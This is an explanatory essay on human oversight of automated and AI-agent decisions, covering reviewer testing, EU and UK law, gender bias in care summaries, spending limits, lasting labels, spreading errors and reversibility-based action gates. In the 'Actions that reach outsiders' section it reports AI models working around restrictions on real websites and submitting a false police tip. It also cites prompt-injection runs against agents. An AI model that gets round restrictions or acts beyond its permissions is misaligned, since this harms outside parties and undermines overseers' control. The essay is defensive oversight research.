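An employer can test whether its reviewers catch the software's errors by adding cases to their queue in which the output is known to be wrong, such as a fictional applicant with excellent qualifications and a poor score. It then counts how many of these the reviewers correct. Airport security services test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

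Suppose a reviewer corrects 20 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 40 per cent. In the same month she correctly overrides 20 of the software's real outputs. If the real errors were about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the software made about 50 of them (20 divided by 0.4) and she missed about 30. Nobody could have worked out from the override rate alone that those missed errors affected about 30 people.

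The estimate depends on the quality of the planted cases. If they are absurd, such as a surgeon rejected for a nursing post, the reviewer will catch nearly all of them and the employer will overrate her. The employer also has to remove the planted cases before they affect anyone. Reviewers who know about the test may be more careful for a while, which may be welcome if the tests continue.

Planting errors works only where someone knows the right answer, and many judgments, such as whether a candidate is "adaptable", are matters of opinion. For these, an employer could give a sample of applications to a second reviewer who doesn't see the software's output. If the usual reviewers agree with the software on 97 applications out of 100, but reviewers who haven't seen its output agree with it on only 80, the gap suggests that seeing the output is changing reviewers' decisions.

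That influence isn't necessarily harmful, since the software may have detected something that people overlook. Two people deciding blind might also agree only 80 times, in which case the software disagrees with a person about as often as another person would. To find out who was right, the employer would have to examine the disputed applications closely. But the comparison at least shows whether the reviewer adds her own judgement, which is what the law is meant to establish.

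Both methods need only a sample of cases. Spot checks don't make the unchecked decisions human ones, but they show with little effort whether the reviewers who are supposed to examine every case really do. In its draft, the ICO asks for a record of how a person was involved in each decision. A log of a click and a time would show an inspector that someone was there, but the inspector could use a catch rate to tell whether that person's involvement mattered.

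### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, and this creates a conflict with Article 22. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

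Sarra (2025) examines how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-making*. The AI Act is meant to add protection for the riskiest systems, but complying with it can take a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, which could leave people with less protection. For example, an employer that buys high-risk software to rank applicants must appoint someone to oversee it. The employer can then argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated, so Article 22's prohibition doesn't apply and applicants have no right under that article to human intervention or to contest the result. The AI Act gives them a right to an explanation, but not to have a person reconsider the decision.

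The argument matters in practice because the AI Act requires an overseer to have nearly the same qualities that the ICO looks for in a reviewer. An employer could use the same training certificate and job description as evidence for both. But an overseer may monitor the system as a whole for faults and strange results without considering any particular applicant. For most high-risk systems, the Act does not require a person to examine each output.

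Sarra, as Mike reports, would treat a decision as solely automated unless the controller can show that a person intervened specifically and materially in that case, in a way that would have altered the outcome. General monitoring is not enough. Under this test, even if the employer appointed an overseer to comply with the AI Act, it would still owe applicants the protection of Article 22 unless someone had also properly considered each application.

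The phrase about altering the outcome causes problems if it covers only outcomes that a person actually changed. Suppose a loan officer studies 1,000 applications, agrees with the software on 970 and changes the other 30. On that reading, the 970 decisions are solely automated, however much work she did, and an applicant's rights depend on whether she happened to agree with the software. A bank could also reduce its duties by encouraging officers to change results needlessly.

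It makes more sense to ask whether the officer would have changed the outcome if the evidence had warranted it. Mike's own formulation, which refers to the capacity and opportunity to reach a different conclusion, supports this test. The test protects a careful officer who agrees with the software, but it is harder to prove because it concerns what she would have done in a case that didn't arise. The 30 changes are some evidence. Planted errors are better evidence because they create cases in which she ought to disagree. If she catches 45 out of 50, the bank can fairly claim that her agreement with the other 970 was meaningful. If she catches only five, her signature on an applicant's refusal gives a court very little evidence of meaningful review.

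## How basic tasks become consequential

The gate lets the AI system finish tasks that look routine, such as summarising a file, paying a small refund or filling in a web form, so even a careful reviewer never sees them. Some of these tasks cause serious harm later, even though treating them as routine was reasonable given the information available at the time. Someone may rely on the summary, or the refunds may add up to a large sum. A label may stay in a person's file for years, a false note may spread from one system to another, and the web form may belong to a stranger.

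### Summaries that other people rely on

More than half of England's local authorities use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in social work, Lepone (2025) reports. The models are attractive because writing up cases takes more time than any other task in health and long-term care, and one person's records can span decades, as Rickman (2025) notes in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. Some people have also come to avoidable harm because a care worker didn't know about an important detail in the file.

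Like a hiring manager with 400 CVs, a care manager choosing which cases are urgent may read only the summary of such a file, so the summary can affect that choice even though writing it looks routine.

Rickman tested whether these summaries depend on the person's sex, using descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in one London authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. Removing duplicates, very long texts and texts that would make no sense with the sex changed left 617 descriptions. A language model then wrote a second version of each in which only the sex differed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

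Since the two versions contained the same facts, an even-handed model should mention health problems equally often for men and women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Google's Gemma did:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
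| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The overall gap is modest, about 5 per cent for physical health and 8 per cent for mental health, but it is much larger in some pairs. Gemma described one 84-year-old man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". From the same notes with the patient changed to a woman, it wrote that she was "independent and able to maintain her personal care". A manager relying on these descriptions to fill the last place on a care scheme could easily give it to the man.

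Rickman also measured the emotional tone of the summaries, but this evidence is weaker, and harder to interpret than the word counts. Scores from the two tools hardly agreed, and Rickman had to discard a third tool because it gave identical texts different scores depending on the person's sex.

Gemma mostly left things out, so checking each summary for false statements would not have revealed the problem. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that might have been invented and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. A social worker who compared a woman's summary with her file might find every sentence true and approve it. The social worker would have to see what the model wrote about an otherwise identical man to notice what was missing.

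The study did not follow any summary to a care decision, so the effect on services is an inference. Rickman accepts that meeting the person should correct some first impressions, but thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct all of them. That seems right, given how readily people in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed biased recommendations, although a recommendation influences a decision more strongly than a summary does. Rickman's study also used short notes and small models from 2024, and its favourable result for Llama 3 may not apply to other material. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia text.

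In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, Rickman calls for AI systems to be transparent, rigorously tested for bias and subject to robust legal oversight. Testing is the most practical of these, since the code for Rickman's test is public. A council could swap the sex in a few hundred of its own records, compare the summaries before it buys a product, and repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes the model. However, the method does not cover notes about domestic violence and sex-specific conditions, which Rickman had to exclude because swapping the sex would have changed the situation. A poor summary could be especially harmful in those cases.

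Even a well-tested summary can end up being used in a way nobody considered. A council might approve software that summarizes cases for handovers between social workers. Later, the panel that allocates funding might start reading the summaries too because they are convenient. If the panel relies on them heavily, the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment suggests that producing the summary has become part of the decision, even though the software is still doing exactly what the council approved.

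### Small steps that add up

An online shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to £500 and requires a person's approval for anything larger. Over a month, the agent pays the same customer four refunds of £480. The shop has paid out £1,920 without anyone looking at the account, although a single refund of £501 would have gone to a manager. The customer may be honest, and the agent has followed its instructions.

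Spending limits are a common way to control agents. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, published in January 2026 as part of a report on AI agents, gives the example of a person who lets an agent make purchases up to a certain amount and has it ask permission above that. The limit is clear and easy to apply, but it applies to each payment separately.

A running total fixes the simplest version of the problem. If the £500 limit covers everything a customer has received in the past 30 days, the second refund brings the total to £960 and the gate sends it to a manager. The EU's 2018 regulation on secure payments used the same idea. As adopted, it let banks skip the usual identity check for online payments of up to €30, but required the check once earlier unchecked payments exceeded €100 in total or, if the bank chose to count payments instead, once there had been more than five.

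The shop still has to decide which refunds to add together and over what period. A total for each customer would miss 40 refunds of £480 to different accounts, worth £19,200 altogether. A total for the agent would catch them, but if the shop normally refunds £3,000 a day, a low limit would hold up legitimate refunds by midday and a high one would allow large losses. A customer who claims £480 every 31 days never exceeds a 30-day limit but receives more than £5,000 in a year. If the shop runs two agents that keep separate totals, a customer can get a refund from each before either total triggers a review.

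Mike describes an investigation of the food-delivery company Deliveroo by Italy's data-protection authority. Deliveroo's software ranked its riders, and the ranking determined who could get delivery slots at the busiest times. Losing one slot had little effect on a rider, but the pattern of allocations shaped riders' earnings and prospects. For that reason, the authority found that the ranking system made automated decisions under Article 22.

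Mike generalizes from cases like this one, arguing that individually minor automated steps should count together once their combined effect on someone's access to work, credit, services or public benefits is significant. This applies both to a series of steps that leads to one outcome, such as the filters in a recruitment process, and to the same step repeated many times, as when a lender's software keeps adjusting a customer's credit limit. A company could not then escape the rules by pointing out that each adjustment was small.

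The principle is attractive, but Mike overstates the legal support for it by calling the cases a consistent and uniform response across Europe. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court did not find the effect of Uber's ride allocation significant. Deliveroo is also an imperfect example, because a ranking changes a rider's standing on the platform, which would meet Mike's own test without combining the effects of several decisions. The Amsterdam appeal ruling on Uber's pricing supports the principle better, because the judges considered successive fares together.

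Mike's proposed remedy is the data protection impact assessment, a written study of risks that the GDPR already requires before high-risk processing. A platform should use it to examine the combined effect of its software over time and set "impact thresholds" that trigger human review. For instance, a delivery company could flag any rider whose offered hours over four weeks fall 30 per cent below those of riders with similar availability. If comparable riders get 120 hours and one gets 80, a manager investigates without first having to identify which of several hundred allocations caused the gap.

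Someone has to choose the 30 per cent and the four weeks, and other choices would be just as defensible. The shop's gate can hold back the refund that would break the limit, but the delivery company's threshold flags a rider only after he has lost the 40 hours of work. A shorter period would catch the loss sooner but would also flag many riders who had only had a slow week.

### Labels that stay in the file

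Software can categorize a person in a fraction of a second, and nothing may change that day, but the category can then determine what every later official offers them. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to sort all its jobseekers this way, and the courts argued for five years about whether the sorting was a decision.

Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, describes how the system worked. The AMS began developing it in 2016 and wanted to require its advisers to use it from January 2021. A statistical formula estimated how likely a person was to be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used the person's age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation and career history, as well as the regional job market and how long the AMS had been handling the case. It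 left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing.

The estimate placed each jobseeker in one of three groups, which received different help, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*:

| Estimated chances of work | Help from the AMS |
|---|---|
| High | Quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive support, with access to every service |
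| Low | 90–95 per cent of support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

The low group lost very little on paper, but what they lost could include the course that would have led to a job. The system could also reinforce its own predictions. A woman in the low group who misses the course may stay unemployed for longer. Because the length of her case is one of the inputs, her next score may be even lower, and the formula would appear to have been right about her. Mike adds that the classification leaves a lasting record in the public administration, which may influence how other connected systems treat her.

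Austria's data-protection authority banned the system in August 2020. It objected that the AMS had no adequate legal basis for using the system, and that advisers with shorter appointments might routinely adopt the computed value. A lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, lifted the ban that December because the advisers made the final decision.

Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling, relying on the SCHUFA judgment from two weeks earlier. The court held that the score could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined which group a person entered, even though an adviser made the final choice. Even if training and instructions showed that advisers didn't rely on the score alone, it could still be decisive. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had never established what else the advisers considered or how much weight it carried.

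On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers retained full authority and could use additional information to override the system. The court did not allow a further ordinary appeal, though the data-protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

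The court relied on safeguards more specific than a general right to disagree. According to PPC Land, an adviser always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their chances. Advisers could ask a designated colleague to check a doubtful score, and the AMS monitored how often they changed scores so that it could step in if an adviser accepted them all. When an adviser corrected a classification, the software could not later overwrite the correction. This rule helps prevent a wrong label from lasting, since the next recalculation might otherwise restore it.

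It is still hard to know whether the safeguards would have worked. A pilot began in late 2018, but the compulsory version never started, so nobody could measure how often busy advisers nationwide would have departed from the score. The court saw no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive. Austria's controls were much stricter than those in Poland, where clerks hardly ever changed a jobseeker's profile, but the ruling seems to rest more on the design of Austria's controls than on results.

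The AMS gained little from winning. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, including development work that its head, Johannes Kopf, valued at about €2.5 million. Kopf said the service would not revive the system. On whether sorting people into three groups was routine, the regulator in effect said no in 2020, one court said yes, a higher court said perhaps not, and the answer five years later was yes again.

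A label would do less damage if it expired. An employment office could delete each classification after six months unless an adviser renewed it, and could show the date and main reasons next to it. An official who sees "low, March 2026, mainly because of a health impairment" instead of only "low" knows to ask whether the person has recovered.

### Errors that spread between systems

A label like that may be fair when an official applies it but go out of date later. An AI agent can also store something that was never true, because language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. A hallucination in a single answer misleads one reader, but an agent can also save it to a memory it consults in later tasks, write it to a database or pass it to another agent. The ICO calls the result "cascading hallucinations" because the false information spreads to other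 places or to later stages of a decision.

The recruitment assistant shows that a basic task can become consequential through ordinary steps. While summarising 400 CVs, it comes to an applicant who spent six years in Toronto and stores the note "needs a work visa", but she is a British citizen. A second agent, which arranges interviews, reads the note and leaves her off the list because the employer can't sponsor visas. A third repeats the note in a report for the manager. The manager sees the same claim in the applicant's summary and in the report, and reasonably takes one as confirmation of the other, though both come from a single mistake.

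None of these agents did anything that a gate would stop. One wrote a note, one looked something up and one compiled a report. A reviewer who checked the scheduling step would find that the second agent had correctly applied the employer's policy to the information it had. She would find the error only by going back to the CV.

A few errors can affect many tasks when those tasks draw on the same memory. An agent that writes 1,000 notes a month and gets 1 per cent of them wrong makes ten mistakes. If five later tasks, on average, consult each note, about 50 tasks use false information. The error rate for notes doesn't measure how many people the notes affect, even if the rate sounds tolerable.

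There is less evidence for this than for summaries or labels. The ICO explains the mechanism and reports that the people it consulted expect inaccurate memories to have a significant effect across multiple decisions, but it describes no incident of this harming someone. The mechanism requires only a false statement and a shared place to store it, and agents commonly have both. We don't know how often it leads to a wrongly rejected applicant or a refused payment.

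British law already requires organisations to keep personal information accurate and to correct mistakes promptly. The ICO says the fix can range from simply resetting an agent's preferences to fundamentally changing the model, depending partly on whether the error is in short-term or long-term memory. Correcting the original note is often the easy part, because the employer would also have to find the copy in the report, the effect on the interview list and anything the second agent had stored for its own use.

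This is much easier if every note includes its source and date. An employer could then require the agent to reread the source before using a note to exclude someone. Rereading one CV takes almost no effort, and it would have prevented the Toronto applicant's exclusion. But the rule depends on the agent recognising when it is about to exclude someone, and leaving a name off a calendar doesn't look like an exclusion.

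The ICO also says organisations may need supervisor agents, because people may be unable to monitor a growing number of agents. A supervisor that consults only the same memory would find the scheduling agent's conduct consistent with the record, so it would need access to the CVs as well. The ICO notes that dividing work among specialised agents may improve accuracy but can make it even harder to trace which data the system used and where it made a decision.

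### Actions that reach outsiders

Filling in a web form is one of the most basic tasks an agent does, but the agent can use a form to search a train timetable or to report a crime.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller AI models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026) cover the incident and the police's reaction.

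Anthropic published its own account on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reported that during testing and internal use, its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

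Anthropic may well be right to call the impact minimal in the cases it found, but the company was assessing its own conduct, and the impact of a false tip depends on what the recipient does with it. If a detective had believed this tip, they could have wasted days investigating it. A false tip that names someone could send the police to that person's home.

Harm from an agent's mistake is most likely to go unnoticed when the only person affected has no connection with the agent. A programmer whose coding agent deletes the wrong files will probably find out the same day, because the files are missing. When an agent sends a false message to a stranger, its user loses nothing and has no reason to check. The stranger may not know that an AI system wrote the message, or which company to contact. The ICO warns that when human involvement is limited, harm from an agent's mistakes, including harm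 to third parties, may continue for longer before anyone notices and corrects it.

Data-protection law does not cover this kind of harm well, because submitting a tip is hardly a decision about the police officers who have to read it, even if it wastes a lot of their time. An organisation that relied only on the legal test would class the submission as routine.

Cutting off the internet effectively prevents an agent from misleading the police during a test, but it makes the test less realistic. It also won't work for customers who need an agent to book hotels or write to job applicants. A looser rule would let the agent read any website and send information to recipients on a list, but a person would have to approve the first message to anyone else. An employer inviting twelve candidates to interview would get twelve approval requests, which is tolerable, but a sales team whose agent writes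 to 500 new contacts a day would soon approve everything.

Something other than the agent has to enforce any rule. Anthropic's models mostly got past the restrictions they encountered, so telling an agent not to contact outsiders offers limited protection. Blocking such messages with network software is safer, provided the agent has no other way to send them.

### What an organisation can see in advance

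Some of these dangers are visible when an organisation first gives a task to an AI system, and others appear only in its later effects:

| How the task becomes consequential | What shows when the task is granted | What shows only later |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on a summary | Its intended readers | New readers, and what the summaries tend to omit |
| Small steps add up | That the step can repeat | The total for each person |
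| A label lasts | That the software stores it, and who can see it | How closely officials follow it |
| An error spreads | That agents share a memory | The false entry and its copies |
| An action reaches outsiders | Which sites and addresses the agent can contact | Ways round the restriction, and what recipients do |

Lasting labels and contact with outsiders are the easiest to spot in advance, because they follow from the system's design. Before switching the system on, an organisation can check whether it will store a judgement about a person that others will use, and whether it can send anything to someone who hasn't agreed to receive it. If either is true, the organisation has a good reason not to treat the task as routine, even if each action looks harmless.

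Accumulating payments can be spotted during the work if someone has set up a running total and the gate checks it before each payment. Evidence of lost work, slanted summaries and stored errors mostly appears afterwards, across many cases. A gate that examines one action at a time can't find these problems, however accurate it is, because no single action shows them. Finding them takes a separate routine: comparing riders' hours each month, running pairs of swapped records through the summariser, or tracing a sample of stored notes back to their sources.

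The readers of a summary are harder to track because they can change even when the software doesn't. When the council's funding panel starts reading summaries that were approved for handovers, the agent makes the same tool calls and the gate applies the same test. Only the panel members, or someone who knows what they are reading, can tell the council that its approval no longer fits how the summaries are used.

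## Measuring how much an action matters before it is taken

A gate for an AI agent has to judge each tool call within seconds, which leaves no time to get legal advice on what counts as "significant" or to fill in a questionnaire like Canada's. Researchers have tried to replace such terms with criteria a program can assess: how much money an action is likely to lose, whether anyone can undo it, or how many future options it removes.

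### Expected loss

The expected loss from an action is the probability of a mistake multiplied by what the mistake would cost. An agent should act alone when this is less than the cost of asking a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this into a minimum level of confidence. If asking costs c and a mistake costs L, an agent that is right with probability p should act alone when

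p ≥ 1 − c / L

They prove that no other threshold costs less on average, provided the agent's confidence is accurate. Here is the rule with invented numbers for two office tasks:

| | Moving a meeting | Refunding £400 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is wrong | 5% | 2% |
| Cost of a mistake | £10 | £400 |
| Expected loss | £0.50 | £8 |
| Cost of asking | £1 | £3 |
| Confidence required | 90% | 99.25% |
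| Result | Act alone | Ask |

The agent is more likely to be right about the refund, but it should still ask because a mistake would cost much more. It could pay a £20 refund without asking, since the expected loss is only 40p. At £150, the expected loss equals the £3 cost of asking. If the agent's error rate fell from 2 to 1 per cent, that limit would rise to £300. A fixed limit of £500 takes no account of how often the agent is wrong.

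The rule works less well when a mistake is usually cheap but occasionally disastrous. Suppose moving a meeting could, in rare cases, make the company miss a contract deadline and lose £20,000. If this happens once in 100,000 changes, the expected loss rises by 20p to 70p, and the agent should still act alone. If it happens once in 10,000 changes, the expected loss rises by £2 to £2.50, and the agent should ask every time.

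The company probably can't tell which figure is right. Even if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no such accident in its first 10,000 changes. It would need about 30,000 changes without an accident to be reasonably confident that the rate is lower. Until then, the formula's answer is less precise than it looks, because it depends on a guess at the rate.

The cost of asking is uncertain too. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes the reviewer's errors in that cost. If a reviewer misses 40 per cent of the agent's wrong £400 refunds, asking costs £3 for her time plus an expected £3.20 for the mistakes she misses, which is less than the £8 expected cost of not asking. If she misses 70 per cent, asking costs £8.60, which is more than not asking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also accounts for approval fatigue, which makes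 each request less useful as requests become more frequent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested when eight language models ask for help instead of acting alone, using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and film ratings. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Some models acted alone more often than not once this figure reached about 54 per cent, while others did so only when it was more than 91 per cent. A bigger model from the same family was sometimes more willing to act alone and sometimes less.

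The models also misjudged their own accuracy when they weren't given it, and were overconfident in 66 per cent of 304 comparisons. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97 per cent of the time, while the models' actual average accuracy ranged from 75 to 80 per cent. The expected loss from moving a meeting would be 30p at 97 per cent accuracy but £2.20 at 78 per cent, which is more than the cost of asking.

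These models were mostly small and are now outdated, so newer ones may judge themselves better. The training result is probably the most useful. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to work through the calculation, it chose correctly almost every time when it was told its own accuracy, but only about 84 per cent of the time when it had to guess that figure. Models can easily learn the calculation, but someone still has to supply good numbers for it.

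### Confidence that rises with severity

An agent can find the right answer and still have no business acting on it. It might book the best flight under last year's travel policy, or pay a valid invoice that only the finance director may approve. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, therefore propose a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an organisation authorises in advance. An action a is inside the envelope if

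Pr(σ and ε and π and ι, given h and K) ≥ α(R(a))

The left side is the probability that the action meets four conditions:

- σ: it is the task the person meant;
- ε: it rests on acceptable evidence;
- π: it follows a permitted method;
- ι: the agent has the authority to do it.

The agent judges these from what has happened so far (h) and the organisation's rules for the task (K). On the right side, R(a) is the action's severity and α is the confidence required at that severity, which never falls as severity increases.

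In Armesto and Kolb's example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and seat information less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, it may hold a fare and draft a message, but it needs approval to buy a ticket.

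Suppose the agent is 98 per cent sure that each of the four conditions is met, and the conditions are independent. The chance that all four are met is then only about 92 per cent. That might be enough to hold a fare, if the company requires 90 per cent for holds, but not to buy a ticket, if it requires 99 per cent for purchases.

Armesto and Kolb also add a condition for whole sequences of actions, because steps that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. A company might let someone draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. The condition could also include a limit on the running total, which would stop a series of £480 refunds, but someone has to write that limit in.

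The proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb report no test of it. They also don't specify how to measure severity or how fast the required confidence should rise with it. If severity is measured in money, the expected-loss rule can set the required confidence. When asking costs £1, the agent needs 90 per cent confidence to act without asking if a mistake would cost £10, and 99.9 per cent if it would cost £1,000.

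Without such a calculation, people tend to choose round numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a medical agent should ask for help when its chance of success falls below 0.9, and that a threshold of 0.5 is tolerable for an agent that summarises content. Under the expected-loss rule, 0.9 is right only if a medical mistake is ten times as bad as asking a question. That ratio seems far too low for a wrong dose. The two categories can also overlap, since an agent that summarises care records could fall into either.

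### Reversibility classes

It may be easier to tell whether someone can undo a mistake than to put a price on it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes on this basis:

| Class | What can happen afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
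| R2: compensable | A further action can reach an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

A call belongs in R1 only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

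Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a default class based on its broadest effect. Rules about the inputs can then lower the class for a narrowly defined use, such as previewing a file edit without making it. A tool that the software doesn't recognise is classed as R4. An operator can lower a class by documenting a reason, such as a saved copy of the file. They can't do this for a message to an outsider, because the recipient still knows what it said after it is deleted.

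This works surprisingly well for the recruitment agent that ranks 400 applicants and invites twelve. The agent may sort the spreadsheet alone because the sorting can be undone. The gate stops the first invitation because an email to an outsider can't be recalled, and that is the right point for a review. But the manager sees a request to invite someone, with no sign that 388 other people are about to lose their chance. The gate would also stop an email confirming a room booking with an outside venue, because that can't be recalled either.

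Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools with help from AI, putting 62 per cent in R0 and 21 per cent in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 matched the original class, and 67 were higher. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. This suggests that assigning a class still requires a good deal of judgement, though Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the check was not independent.

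They also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents, some of which included planted instructions meant to make the agent misbehave. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A gate based on the classes, which also tracked whether the agent had already read data, would have stopped that action in all 29. A gate that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped it in 18. The first gate would have stopped the other 11 only because it treated a request for a web page as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 ordinary runs, each gate would have asked for approval about 1,900 times.

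You also can't tell much from an action's class about how much is at stake. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses a similar scheme in which moving a calendar event can be corrected later, but a refund is "destructive" and needs the user's confirmation. This scheme gives the same answers as the expected-loss rule for the meeting and the £400 refund, but not for a £2 refund, which needs confirmation however little the shop would lose.

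Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. Their software looks for a way to undo each proposed step, using relationships and weights that people wrote in advance, and gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80, so a single irreversible step is enough to stop one.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but Qwen3.5-27B's average on the retail tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the gate prevented. Blocking irreversible actions unsurprisingly makes an agent less useful, because those actions are often what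 the customer wants.

### Who can undo an action, how soon and at what cost

Unlike the size of a payment, the reversibility of an action depends on who is trying to undo it. If an employee's agent deletes a shared folder that only an administrator can restore, the deletion is easy for the administrator to undo but hard for the employee. A gate that screens actions by reversibility therefore has to account for whose authority the agent is using.

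Undoing an action after a delay can erase work that other people have done in the meantime. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent changed a text file, someone else edited a separate paragraph, and the software then restored the saved original. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A second method compared versions of the file and reversed only the agent's change, which kept the later edit. When both edits affected the same line, a person had to decide what to do.

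Small technical details can also change how much an action matters. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and reopened it, text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A gate that receives only the instruction to close a tab therefore doesn't have enough information to predict whether unsaved text will be lost.

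Reversing an action may not undo the losses it caused, such as the fares that Uber's blocked drivers missed. A shop that refunds the wrong customer can ask for the money back, but chasing it takes time and may not work. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later, so the losses from that step include everything that follows from it.

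### When reading closes off an option

Most permission systems treat reading as harmless, and Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy lets an agent read without asking. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested whether language models notice when reading has a downside. Zhang wrote 60 short puzzles in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so it can no longer change that part of the past.

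In one puzzle, a dance troupe needs a dragon head, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that it was loaded onto the troupe's van. The agent can go back and load it. If the agent first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70 per cent chance that the photo shows the head still in the hall, in which case the agent can't load it. Looking at the photo reduces the chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent.

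Thirty of the puzzles contained a record that the agent should not have read. DeepSeek Flash read it in 4 per cent of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28 per cent, GPT-6 Luna in 39 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56 per cent and GPT-4o-mini in 72 per cent. When Zhang attached to every record a short reminder that reading it could make some changes impossible, the rates for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet fell to 6 per cent or less. These three models could work out the consequences, but usually needed prompting.

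The rates don't show how often reading causes harm in practice, because nobody can travel back in time. But Zhang gives two ordinary examples: a read receipt tells the sender that someone has seen a message, and some laboratory tests use up the only sample. Another arises in recruitment, where an employer may want to choose between applicants without knowing about their health. If the employer's agent opens a medical form and mentions a condition in a summary, deleting the summary won't make the manager who read it forget the condition.

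### Impact measures

Researchers had a version of this problem before language models could use tools. In reinforcement learning, software learns by receiving rewards for its results. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase, because nobody told it to care about vases. Listing everything it should leave alone would be hopeless, so researchers tried subtracting a general penalty for changing the world:

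reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β sets how much that difference matters.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the difference by the options an agent has removed:

d(s; s′) = the average, over all possible states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

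R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

A robot is in a room laid out as a three-by-three grid, with a box in the middle square. The robot can push the box but not pull it. If we count only the box's position, there are nine possible states, and the robot can reach all of them from the start. Once the box is against the middle of a wall, the robot can slide it into either corner but can't get behind it to push it away from the wall, so only three positions remain. The robot can't move the box at all once it is in a corner.

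| Where the robot pushes the box | Positions still reachable | Penalty for being unable to return to the start | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the middle of a wall | 3 of 9 | 1 | 6/9, or 0.67 |
| Into a corner | 1 of 9 | 1 | 8/9, or 0.89 |

A simple reversibility test penalises both pushes equally, because the robot can't restore the original position after either one. Relative reachability penalises the push into the corner more. In experiments on a slightly larger grid, Krakovna and colleagues found that the relative reachability penalty led the software to take a longer route to avoid trapping the box in a corner, while the simpler penalty did not.

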